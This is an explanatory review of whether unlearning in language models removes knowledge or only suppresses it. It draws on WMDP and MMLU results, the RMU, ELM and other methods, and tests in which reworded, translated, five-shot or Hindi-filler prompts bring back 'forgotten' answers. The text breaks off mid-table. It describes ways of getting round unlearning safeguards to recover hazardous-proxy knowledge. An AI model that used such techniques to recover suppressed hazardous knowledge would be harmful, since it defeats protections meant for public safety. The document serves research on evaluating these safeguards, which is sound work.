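# Do unlearned language models forget a topic or only detect it? The evidence from reworded questions and changed context

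## What does unlearning promise, and what is a surface cue?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Interest in it grew with European privacy law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers have often read that right as covering the models that companies train on the data, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). Scrapping a whole model over one person's objection would be extreme, so they looked for ways to remove that person's data from it. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the aim has since widened to copyrighted books and whole subjects, such as the biology that could help someone make a weapon.

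A single wrong answer on the forgotten subject doesn't show whether an unlearned model has lost the fact. The model may still hold it and fail because something in the question's wording triggers a block that the unlearning put in place.

### The forget set and the retain set

To make a model unlearn something, a developer starts with a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose and a retain set of texts on which its behaviour should stay the same. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set from the start. Training such a model for comparison is rarely practical at the size of current systems, because it means repeating the whole training run.

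Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, turn the ideal into a definition. Unlearning succeeds approximately when

Dist(U, R) ≤ τ

Here U is the range of models that the unlearning procedure can produce, and R is the range that retraining without the forget set can produce. Both are ranges because training involves chance. Dist is the chosen measure of distance, and τ is the tolerance. The distance can compare the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or only their behaviour on a collection of prompts. Models that match on one set of prompts can differ on another, so a behavioural comparison is only as good as the prompts it uses.

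Yoon and his co-authors would reserve the word "unlearning" for work that meets this definition. Much of the work called unlearning does not, because nobody can list the exact documents that make up "dangerous chemistry", or agree on whether the model should lose only weapon instructions or much of ordinary chemistry too. Most of the literature still uses the word in its wider sense. Even there, the retrained model is a useful comparison, because a never-exposed model, one whose training data left the topic out, shows what real ignorance looks like. It writes normal sentences, guesses, and is sometimes partly right.

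### Why not filter the training data?

Instead of unlearning a topic, a developer could keep it out of the training data. One objection is the cost of retraining a finished model, which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, count against filtering at scale. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, add that someone can put the missing knowledge back into a filtered model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new texts). A company that serves a model over the internet could apply unlearning after such fine-tuning and before anyone queries the model. Most people who use a model also have no say in what went into its training data.

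*DETER* (2026), a study of how well models resist attempts to train a subject back in, calls filtering "substantially more durable" than unlearning. It also notes that a model can learn the unwanted subject even after sophisticated data selection.

Unlearning is meant to offer stronger protection than refusal training. Developers already train models to decline harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model stays safer even then, because the hazardous knowledge is no longer there to extract. If unlearning only teaches the model to fail when a question looks dangerous, it offers much the same protection as refusal.

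### Measuring the loss: WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues also supplied the standard test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) gives a count of 1,273 for the biology part. Specialists wrote the questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover the precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and reviewers removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues think a low score probably means that the model lacks knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together.

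Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the goal of unlearning is a score close to that. Li and colleagues take the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. Under rules that count an unusable reply as wrong, a score can fall well below 25%. The unlearning method does not use the questions. For biology, the forget set was a collection of research papers, and the retain set was Wikitext, general text from Wikipedia.

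A model could also fall to 25% because it has lost its abilities in general, so researchers check for damage with a second test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which asks multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. When Li and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B, a small openly available model, its biology score on WMDP fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Within MMLU, the college biology score held up, but the scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the unlearned ones, dropped sharply.

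### The main methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse to the forget set, usually alongside normal training on the retain set to limit the harm. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) penalises a forget-set answer according to how probable it still is compared with the original model, so the adjustments shrink as the answer becomes less probable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) points out a side effect: the probability removed from the forget set shifts to other text, including paraphrases of the same content.

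Refusal training teaches the model to decline or reply "I don't know" when a question concerns the forget set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, pushes the model's internal state on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction while keeping the state steady on the retain set.

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), from Gandikota and colleagues, trains a model to write about the forgotten topic as a novice would. Its training target is the original model's next-word probabilities, raised for words that are more likely when a label attributes the text to a novice than when a label attributes it to an expert. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, ELM lowered the biology score from 82.7% to 33.1% and MMLU by about two points. The same team found RMU much weaker on Llama3-8B than Li and colleagues had found it on Zephyr. The biology score fell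 only to 49.4%, while MMLU fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. The team was comparing a rival method with its own, but the gap suggests that a method's results on one model may not carry over to another.

### Erasure, suppression and the topic detector

Erasure removes knowledge from the model's weights, while suppression leaves it there but keeps it from reaching the output. Some methods aim only at suppression, which *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, presents as the pragmatic choice because full and irreversible removal is hard to guarantee. Yoon and colleagues take a similar view of most of the methods above. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing the likelihood of certain outputs, RMU as obfuscating the internal state, and refusal training as a policy on when to answer. Shankar and colleagues also describe an intermediate level, at which the knowledge has weakened inside the model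 but can still return in part.

One way to suppress information is with a topic detector, a learned function that recognises inputs on the forgotten topic and disrupts the answers. The idea owes much to *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), which tested RMU and LLMU, a gradient-ascent method, and concluded that both probably "learn a filter" and leave the information in place. One test replaced the technical jargon in a question with common words, on the hunch that the jargon made the models fail.

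That vocabulary is an example of a surface cue, a feature of the prompt that can change while the fact asked for stays the same. Other surface cues are the question's language, the text before it, and its framing, such as a quiz or a poem. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a finding that a change to a model's facts about "cheese" did not carry over to the French "fromage". Script can matter even within one language. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned material in English passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script.

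A cue need not be a word. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that an unlearned model, when asked about authors' names, had largely stopped producing the usual answer sentence, but that when the researchers supplied the sentence without the name, the model filled in the right name about nine times in ten.

Cue dependence is how much an unlearned model's failure to answer changes when only surface cues change. Two hypotheses about unlearning predict different results. If unlearning erased the knowledge, removing the cue from a question on the topic should make no difference, because the model no longer has the answer, and inserting the cue into an unrelated question should do no harm, because that answer never depended on the forgotten topic. If unlearning taught the model to detect the topic, removing the cue should bring the answer back, and inserting it into an unrelated question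 should make the model fail where it would otherwise answer correctly.

### A model made to forget beekeeping

Suppose a developer takes a model that knows beekeeping well and makes it unlearn the subject, using beekeeping manuals as the forget set. A tester then gives the model four prompts. The prompts about bees all ask how many days a worker honeybee takes to grow from egg to adult (about 21), with four numbers to choose from.

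| Prompt | Prediction if the knowledge is erased | Prediction if a topic detector blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| With jargon: "How many days after oviposition does a worker emerge from capped brood?" | A guess, right one time in four | A guess or a garbled reply |
| Without jargon: "The insect that makes honey lays an egg, which grows into an ordinary female. After how many days does the adult crawl out?" | A guess | Usually 21 |
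| After filler: a paragraph on the history of the bicycle, then the jargon question word for word | A guess | Perhaps 21 |
| An unrelated sum: "An apiary fills 40 jars of honey from each of three supers and sells 75. How many jars are left?" | 45 | A wrong or garbled reply |

A model never exposed to text about bees could do the sum without knowing that a super is the box where a hive stores its honey.

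The predictions are less clear-cut than they look in the table. The filler paragraph leaves every beekeeping term in place, so it restores the answer only if the detector responds to the prompt as a whole or to its opening. A detector that responds to the word "brood" anywhere in the prompt would still be triggered. The question without jargon still contains "honey". If that word is enough to trigger the detector, the model will fail to answer just as it would under erasure, and the test can't distinguish the two because the rewording changed too little.

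The test also needs a fact that the rewording doesn't give away. The plain wording contains no hint of 21 days, but a rewording that explained the parts of a hive might reveal the answer to a model that had truly lost it. The tester also has to confirm that the original model answers the plain question correctly, since it may never have linked the everyday description to the fact. A model might fail the sum because unlearning damaged its arithmetic, which the tester can check by asking for the same sum about jars of jam.

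Both hypotheses can be partly true. Unlearning might weaken the model's knowledge of bees and also leave a detector behind. The model would then score higher on the plain question than on the jargon question, but still lower than the original model.

### Judging ignorance from the outside

The distinction matters most to someone who cannot look inside the model. Suppose a developer assures an inspector that a model never learned hazardous biology, and the model scores 26% on WMDP. A model that never saw the material would score about that, and so would one from which unlearning had erased it. A model that kept all the material but detects questions about it might score the same, and only that model could give the answers to a user who asks in everyday words. A very low score is not reassuring either, because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a blanket refusal can push some measures to zero,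 while a model that really lacked the data would not behave that way.

Tests that look beyond a model's replies suggest that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it, but they don't settle the question. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that most left the "deleted" information recoverable inside the model, though this may not apply to chatbots. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout meant to detect knowledge that a model's replies do not show. On a model locked behind a password, the readout scored 0.93, against about 0.30 for items the model did not know. On Google's Gemma-2-9b, it fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after unlearning with RMU, close to the 0.35 for unknown items. That looks like erasure, which seems at odds with the filter that Doshi and Stickland inferred for RMU. On Zephyr-7B, the readout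 fell less, from 0.91 to 0.46.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) also distinguishes between the methods, concluding that ELM appears to suppress knowledge and that RMU removes it more robustly. Li and colleagues were themselves unsure whether RMU removes knowledge or hides it. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states recovered almost nothing, which they took as a sign that the method did more than hide the information. But they also noted that RMU alters only three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

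## Do forgotten answers return when the question is reworded?

Forgotten answers sometimes return when the question is reworded, though less often than the most quoted figures imply. Many of those figures compare a model that wrote gibberish with the same model after it started answering with a letter again, and that letter can still be a guess.

### Harry Potter in Spanish, in Russian and as trivia

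*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did much to establish the practice of testing unlearned models with changed prompts, and set out a collection of such tests. It examined a version of Llama-2-7B, Meta's chat model, that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained this version on text about the series in which generic words replaced its names and terms. They measured the result with a Familiarity score, based on GPT-4's judgments of how well the model continued Harry Potter passages. The unlearned model scored 77% below the original.

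Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Familiarity fell for both the original and the unlearned model, but the unlearned model still scored lower, which suggests that the forgetting carried over to those languages. Llama-2 was too weak in both languages for the test to show much more.

Changing the task mattered more than changing the language. On short trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original, and on questions with two options the gap between the two models shrank greatly. To get a high Familiarity score, the model has to write words from the series, which its training had taught it to avoid. Most trivia questions already contain such words and ask for a fact.

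### Forty-two versions of each question

In November 2024 Doshi and Stickland adapted some of these tests and added their own. They used two models, Zephyr-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for deviating from the original model's behaviour on the retain set.

They unlearned both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and biology in general. For general biology, the forget set was Wikipedia articles filed under biology, and the retain set was drawn from history, physics and philosophy. They tested general biology on ten MMLU topics, including anatomy, nutrition and virology.

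Doshi and Stickland accepted a model once it scored below 20% on the forgotten subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation on which the original Llama scored about 8. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that had only lost the subject would usually have missed the 20% target. A model gets below 20% mainly by failing to give a usable reply. The one model not selected this way was Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, which Li and colleagues had already published. It also scored below 20%, at 14.6%.

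They then changed the questions in several ways. In terms of the beekeeping question:

- As a poem, it becomes a few lines of verse about the worker bee, with the four options left as they were.
- As a conversation, one speaker puts it to another over several turns.
- With the jargon removed, "oviposition" becomes "laying an egg". One version simplifies only the question and another simplifies the options too.
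- With variables, the prompt first defines X as "oviposition" and then asks about X.
- In translation, the question and options appear in one of 11 languages, among them French, Hindi, Telugu and Farsi.

Other versions added filler text to the question or combined it with a poem or conversation. There were also five-shot prompts, which put five solved questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or marketing, before the real one to encourage the model to answer in the same way. These prompts covered 17 subjects, bringing the total to 42 variants.

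For each unlearned model, Doshi and Stickland reported the variant with the highest raw accuracy. Translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi raised the accuracy of Llama with LLMU from 1.0% to 17.8%, which they report as a 1,750% gain. On WMDP biology, translating the questions into Hindi raised the same model's accuracy from 3.0% to 37.4%, or 1,150%. The Farsi gain is larger in percentage terms, but it still leaves accuracy below the 25% expected from random guessing.

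Fine-tuning the unlearned models on generic web text for 1,000 steps restored their accuracy on WMDP biology to 66–73%, compared with 66% and 71% for the two original models. In most cases, 100 steps were enough for full recovery.

Doshi and Stickland base their conclusion about a filter mainly on this recovery. They take the prompt tests as proof that simple methods can get around the filter, but that interpretation depends on how one scores the replies.

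### Three ways to score a reply

Suppose a model gets 100 multiple-choice questions on beekeeping. It answers 40 with a letter, 16 of them correctly, and replies to the other 60 with nonsense.

Raw accuracy counts the nonsense as wrong, so it is 16%. Answered accuracy leaves out the nonsense, so it is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Forced-choice accuracy uses the most probable of the four letters, whatever the model writes. If the model is only guessing on the 60 questions it answered with nonsense, it will get about 15 of them right, and its forced-choice accuracy will be about 31%.

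Both scoring rules can mislead. Raw accuracy falls when a model stops following the answer format, whether or not it has forgotten anything. Accuracy on answered questions depends on which questions the model answers. After unlearning with LLMU, Zephyr gave a usable reply to only about 27% of the WMDP biology questions. It got 68.9% of those right, a slightly higher accuracy than the original model had on nearly the whole set. The questions it answered may have been easier, or the unlearning may have missed them.

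In a multiple-choice test, forced-choice accuracy is the closest measure of knowledge, but it misses refusals because a model trained to reply "I don't know" still ranks the answer letters. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues for reasons like this that researchers should also score free-form answers.

Doshi and Stickland give raw and answered accuracy but not forced-choice accuracy. One can estimate it by counting every unanswered question as a guess:

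answered share = raw accuracy ÷ answered accuracy

corrected accuracy = raw accuracy + 25% × (1 − answered share)

The estimate assumes that when the model's output was unusable, its most probable letter would have been right one time in four. If the model retained the answer and only failed to write it in a usable form, the corrected figure is too low.

The last step sets the result against the original model:

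share of knowledge left = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ (original model's accuracy − 25%)

After unlearning with LLMU, Llama kept about 4% of its WMDP biology knowledge on the original wording and 39% in Hindi, measured as accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The original model scored 71.0%, which is 46 points above chance. On the original wording, the unlearned model got 3.0% of all questions right and 59.4% of those it answered, so it answered about 5%. Guessing on the rest would add 23.7 points, for a total of 26.7%, or 1.7 points above chance. In Hindi, it got 37.4% of all questions right and 48.6% of those it answered, so it answered 77%. Guessing on the rest would add 5.8 points, for a total of 43.2%, or 18.2 points above chance.

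### The headline gains, rescored

The same calculation for every combination in which some variant raised raw accuracy gives the following. (None did so for Zephyr with LLMU on cybersecurity.)

| Test set | Model and method | Best variant by raw accuracy | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Knowledge left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Llama, LLMU | Hindi translation | 3.0% → 37.4% | 26.7% → 43.2% | 4% → 39% |
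| WMDP biology | Llama, RMU | Five-shot, mathematics | 10.8% → 21.3% | 26.7% → 28.8% | 4% → 8% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, LLMU | Bengali translation | 18.5% → 25.4% | 36.8% → 31.3% | 28% → 15% |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr, RMU | Hindi translation | 14.6% → 29.3% | 30.3% → 31.5% | 13% → 16% |
| WMDP cyber | Llama, LLMU | Farsi translation | 1.0% → 17.8% | 25.5% → 33.3% | 2% → 38% |
| WMDP cyber | Llama, RMU | Jargon removed | 6.0% → 16.4% | 26.5% → 26.4% | 7% → 7% |
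| WMDP cyber | Zephyr, RMU | Five-shot, law | 10.6% → 24.1% | 28.9% → 32.9% | 22% → 44% |
| General biology | Llama, LLMU | Five-shot, chemistry | 11.7% → 39.6% | 31.6% → 49.2% | 15% → 54% |
| General biology | Llama, RMU | Five-shot, jurisprudence | 13.6% → 37.6% | 28.7% → 40.4% | 8% → 35% |
| General biology | Zephyr, LLMU | Five-shot, physics | 7.4% → 25.9% | 28.5% → 38.8% | 9% → 35% |
| General biology | Zephyr, RMU | Telugu translation | 9.7% → 29.8% | 28.4% → 30.9% | 9% → 15% |

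In six rows the best variant was a rewording, but only Llama with LLMU gained much knowledge from it, in Hindi and in Farsi. Translation doubled the raw accuracy of Zephyr with RMU on WMDP biology because the model went back to replying with a letter. Its corrected score rose by only about one point, which is within the sampling error on 1,273 questions even before allowing for the fact that Doshi and Stickland picked the best of 42 attempts. The corrected score of Zephyr with LLMU fell when it answered in Bengali.

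Five-shot prompts did better, especially on general biology, where three of the four models recovered between 10 and 18 points. These prompts keep the question's original wording, including its jargon, so the gains can't come from removing a word that gives away the topic. The solved examples may have led the model to answer again, or moved its internal state away from whatever disrupted the reply. On cybersecurity, a gain of a few points greatly changes the share recovered, because the original Zephyr scored only about 43%.

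The corrected figures also have weaknesses. Doshi and Stickland chose the best variant by raw accuracy, so they would have missed a rewording that restored more knowledge but produced fewer usable replies. Their general-biology scores are averages over ten subjects, which makes the division approximate. They also don't report the original models' scores on the reworded questions. Llama probably knows less in Hindi than in English, and if so, a fair comparison would put the share of knowledge left above 39%.

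### The same rewordings with forced-choice scores

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* supplied the forced-choice scores in 2025. Its researchers reran most of the rewordings, some of them on the same published Zephyr model with RMU, and recorded all three scores. (They also repeated the test with filler text, whose effect on ELM was much larger than that of any rewording.)

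| Wording, Zephyr with RMU | Raw accuracy | Answered accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.3% | 38.7% | 30.2% |
| Conversation | 9.4% | 41.2% | 28.9% |
| Poem | 13.1% | 43.7% | 31.1% |
| Jargon removed | 11.9% | 38.8% | 29.7% |
| Variables | 12.3% | 36.4% | 28.5% |
| Hindi translation, two runs | 15.9%, 17.6% | 31.4%, 34.1% | 28.0%, 30.1% |

These figures can be used to check the guessing assumption. On the original wording, the model gave a usable reply to 37% of the questions. On the other 63%, its most probable letter was right 25.2% of the time, and this figure stayed between 24% and 27% across all the rewordings, translations and fillers. So for RMU on Zephyr, the letter probabilities gave no sign that the model knew the answers when its replies were garbled. The corrected score for the original wording is 30.1%, almost the same as the forced-choice score.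 The check doesn't cover LLMU, which was not among the eight methods in the study.

The table also shows that the choice of score can change a finding. The conversational wording lowered raw accuracy by about five points, raised answered accuracy by more than two and lowered forced-choice accuracy by one. A researcher who looked only at answered accuracy would report that conversation and poetry had recovered some knowledge. With Hindi translation, raw accuracy reached 29.3% for Doshi and Stickland but only 15.9% and 17.6% here on the same model, perhaps because the two teams translated differently. Small changes to the prompt affected the model's use of the format, but its estimated knowledge stayed close to 30% throughout.

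The one clear exception among the rewordings was with ELM on Llama-3-8B, where turning the question into a conversation raised forced-choice accuracy from 34.5% to 44.4%. If the original model scored about 69%, as Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) measured for Llama-3-8B in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, the share of knowledge left doubled from about 22% to 44%. The other ELM models barely changed. Accuracy went from 33.0% to 34.7% on the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama, from 28.9% to 30.0% on Mistral-7B, and from 30.2% to 29.8% on Zephyr.

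Five-shot prompts produced no gains for RMU or ELM in the rerun. The solved examples came from WMDP itself, not from unrelated subjects, so the result does not directly contradict the gains that Doshi and Stickland found on general biology.

### Taking out the jargon

Of Doshi and Stickland's variants, the one that removes technical words tests keyword dependence most directly. It did best in only one of their twelve combinations, Llama with RMU on cybersecurity, and the corrected score did not change there.

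The 2025 rerun was much broader, testing the jargon-free questions on 15 unlearned models with forced-choice scoring. Changes in score ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5, with an average loss of half a point. The sampling error on each score is a little over one point, so the results are consistent with removing jargon having no effect on most models and lowering the scores of a few.

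That counts against a detector that depends on technical terms in the question, but other kinds remain possible. The rerun simplified only the questions, so a technical term in an answer option, such as "capped brood", could still have triggered the block. A detector could also respond to the subject itself, whatever the vocabulary. Simplified wording may also lose detail needed to answer a question, which could explain why ELM on Llama-3-8B dropped from 34.5% to 29.9%. To separate these possibilities, a tester would need to remove the jargon from the options too and run the original model on the same simplified questions.

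### Rewording against a never-exposed model

The 25% baseline is a stand-in for real ignorance. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, could measure ignorance directly, because most of their test facts concerned invented authors. They taught the facts to one copy of a model and trained a second copy without them. They then unlearned the facts from the first copy and measured how much probability it still gave to the correct answer:

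R = (p_unlearned − p_never exposed) ÷ (p_taught − p_never exposed)

R is 0 when the unlearned model performs as poorly as the never-exposed model and 1 when unlearning changed nothing. It serves the same purpose as the share of knowledge left, but uses a measured baseline instead of 25%.

The tests covered three small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya) and three methods: RMU, SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) and GradDiff (a form of gradient ascent). Skow and colleagues stopped each run once the model had lost at least 95% of the gap in the language of the forget set, so that a method could not look thorough merely because it had badly damaged the model.

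To test wording within English, the researchers rewrote the questions in up to 24 ways, each of which changed one thing, such as the word order or a synonym. In all three models, phrasings that changed the modal verb (a word such as "can" or "might") left the answer most accessible after unlearning with the SimNPO method. The answer was more accessible with these phrasings in 67.6% of head-to-head comparisons with other phrasings of the same question, down from 77.7% before unlearning. These phrasings therefore already made the fact easier to reach before unlearning, which reduced their advantage.

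Two other types of question gained a little. Questions with a rearranged subordinate clause rose from 54.5% to 58.8%, and questions recast as another type of sentence, such as a request, rose from 53.7% to 58.1%. These gains are weak evidence of cue dependence.

Changing the language had a much larger effect, which grew for RMU and SimNPO when the answer had to change language too. When only the question changed language, RMU and SimNPO each removed about 91% of the gap and GradDiff removed 96%. When both changed, SimNPO removed 82% and RMU only 64%. GradDiff reached 110%, pushing the correct answer below its level in a model that had never seen it. On average, RMU left 75% of the access in each model's worst language, which was most often Russian.

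RMU's weakness here is compatible with its steady 30% on the translated WMDP questions. The model answers those multiple-choice questions with only a letter, so the test resembles the case where only the question changes language, and RMU did fairly well there.

In one example, Skow and colleagues unlearned a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The model's probability for the correct answer fell from 0.538 to under 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Hindi's own script. On average, the pattern held for both SimNPO and RMU, whichever script was used for unlearning. Both prompts use the same words in the same language, so it is hard to explain the difference by saying the fact was erased.

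A developer could respond by unlearning in every language. Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in all six languages a model had learned the facts in, rather than in English alone, cut the share of replies that fully revealed the forgotten fact from 55% to 14%, but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%.

Other studies of small sets of facts have had mixed results. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B on rephrased Harry Potter questions and found that the model forgot almost nothing under any of the unlearning methods tested. The unlearned models' answers still had a word-overlap score above 90%, and their probability score differed by up to 43 points from that of a model never exposed to the material.

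*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) found the opposite for diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words throughout a text rather than strictly from left to right. On paraphrased questions about the invented authors, the model scored high on the facts to be forgotten before unlearning and near zero after the paper's method was applied. However, the paper describes the replies to the original questions as empty, and an empty reply scores zero whether the fact is gone or only blocked.

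### Counting the worst of many rewordings

Several recent evaluations ask each question in many ways and count the fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 15 paraphrases of each question in a new set of obscure facts. They asked each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three solved questions from the retain set. Another language model judged whether each free-form reply was right. This is a sensible standard for a developer who has promised to delete someone's data, since one successful phrasing is enough to expose it.

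In these tests, the stricter rule raised the accuracy of the unlearned models by up to 43%, but it also raised that of the original Llama-3.2-3B, which had unlearned nothing, by 31%. Much of the apparent recovery therefore comes from having more attempts, and the fair measure is how much more the unlearned model's accuracy rises than the original's.

The worst-case rule would not work on four-option questions, because a model that guesses independently on nine versions of a question has a 92% chance (1 − 0.75⁹) of getting at least one right. Free-form questions with many possible answers avoid most of this problem. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the rule for the forget set but not for the retain set, because a model that still knows the answer may respond to a paraphrase with an equally valid answer in different words.

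JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, scored 0% on the new set under the worst-case rule. It trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget-set questions, so the score shows that the refusal covered every rewording they tried. The score alone doesn't show whether the fact is gone. In their tests, further training on other topics brought back little of the lost knowledge, which makes simple suppression less likely.

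The amount recovered by the most effective prompt varies greatly with the unlearning method. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya tried a range of harsher prompt changes, including adversarially optimised ones, and took the best result. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose only from 25% to 28% for RMU on Llama-3-8B, but from 26% to 60% for SimNPO. The two models had scored almost the same on the original questions.

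## Do forgotten answers return when unrelated text comes first?

With one unlearning method, ELM, unrelated text before the question brings back many of the forgotten answers, and Hindi text brings back most of them. With the seven other methods tested the same way, unrelated text brings back little or nothing.

The test comes from Doshi and Stickland, who put a passage of English, Hindi or dummy Latin before each question without changing the question. Filler text was never the most effective of their 42 variants on any model they tested, but they did not test ELM. Yeonwoo Jang, Shariqah Hossain, Ashwin Sreevatsa and Diogo Cruz tested it in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (June 2025), which also supplied the forced-choice scores for the rewordings.

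### Eight methods and three fillers

Jang and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP and unlearned models from three families: Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3. Besides RMU, ELM and GradDiff, they tested five methods:

- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) aims to stop later fine-tuning from restoring what the model lost.
- RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal state during training so that the unlearning holds up better.
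- RR (Representation Rerouting) diverts the internal states that harmful text produces.
- RepNoise (Representation Noising) makes those states resemble random noise.
- PB&J (PullBack & proJect) is a newer method based on projections.

To check for general damage, they used tinyMMLU, a selection of 100 MMLU questions. With so few questions, a difference of five points between two models could be due to chance.

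The three fillers are all unrelated to the questions, but they differ in length and content as well as language. The English one is ten whimsical sentences about cats, magicians and fresh bread, roughly 170 words long. The Latin one is about 90 words of standard "lorem ipsum" printer's text. The Hindi one is a coherent passage of about 200 words, with a greeting to the reader and an explanation that it is dummy text for page layouts and contains no real information.

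### Hindi filler and ELM

Unlearning with ELM reduced Zephyr's forced-choice accuracy from 66.5% to 30.2%. Putting Hindi filler before the same questions raised it to 57.1%, while English or Latin filler raised it to about 40%. The share of knowledge left was about 12% with no filler, 36% with English or Latin filler, and 77% with Hindi filler.

The Hindi effect appeared in every ELM model that Jang and colleagues tested, including two ELM versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from different model collections.

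| Model unlearned with ELM | No filler | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2% | 39.8% | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, second version | 32.5% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 54.7% |

On the base version of Llama-3-8B, Hindi filler raised the score from 34.5% to 59.2%, while Latin filler left it almost unchanged at 34.3%. Gandikota and colleagues measured the original Llama models at about 71%. Relative to that baseline, Hindi filler raised the share of knowledge left in the three Llama versions from about 20% or less to between 62% and 74%.

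These gains of 18 to 27 points are far too large to be sampling error, and the filler can't have supplied the answers, since a note about page layout contains no biology. Most of the knowledge that ELM appeared to remove must therefore still have been in the weights. The English and Latin results are much less uniform. On Mistral they are within two points of the score without filler, so the smaller effect on Zephyr may not be general.

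The 66.5% is the original Zephyr's score on plain questions. A stricter comparison would give the original model the filler too. Unrelated text usually lowers scores, as *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found for reasoning models. If the Hindi passage also lowered the original's score, the unlearned model's recovery would be higher than 77%. Added text can also help on particular items. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tested models that had not unlearned anything and found that extra text in the prompt made some memorised passages retrievable and others no longer retrievable. It seems unlikely that such shifts would add up to 27 points in one direction, but only testing the original model with the filler can rule it out.

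### Errors in the published ELM figures

The row for ELM on Zephyr without filler contains an error. It exactly matches the row for questions translated into Vietnamese in every column except raw accuracy. In the Vietnamese row, the model answered 94.0% of the questions and got 30.5% of those right, which gives the printed raw accuracy of 28.6%. The row without filler has the same two figures but a raw accuracy of 18.3%. With 30.5% of its answers right, the model would have had to answer only about 60% of the questions to score 18.3% overall.

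Someone probably copied the Vietnamese figures into another row, or that row's figures into the Vietnamese one. The paper's text puts usable replies at about 90%, but if 18.3% is the true figure, ELM left Zephyr failing to give a usable reply far more often than that implies. This would be consistent with the other rows, because the model gave usable replies to only 67% of the questions with jargon removed. It would also mean that the filler repaired the format of the replies as well as their content, since 99% of replies were usable after Hindi text.

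The central result still holds, because the 30.2% without filler does not depend on that row. A second table in the appendix gives the same figure for the same model, and Gandikota and colleagues reported 29.7% in their own tests. But comparing the raw accuracies, 18.3% and 57.3%, would overstate the recovery by 12 points.

Scores also vary between measurements. The second table gives 55.1% for Hindi filler instead of 57.1%, 37.8% for Latin instead of 40.0%, and 35.2% for English instead of 39.8%. The Hindi effect is nearly the same in both tables, but the English effect is only half as large in the second.

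### The other seven methods

Jang and colleagues tested all eight methods on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the methods can be compared. The scores are forced-choice accuracy, except in the tinyMMLU column, which measures general ability.

| Method | tinyMMLU | No filler | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 58.1% | 32.5% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 54.7% |
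| PB&J | 61.2% | 32.3% | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
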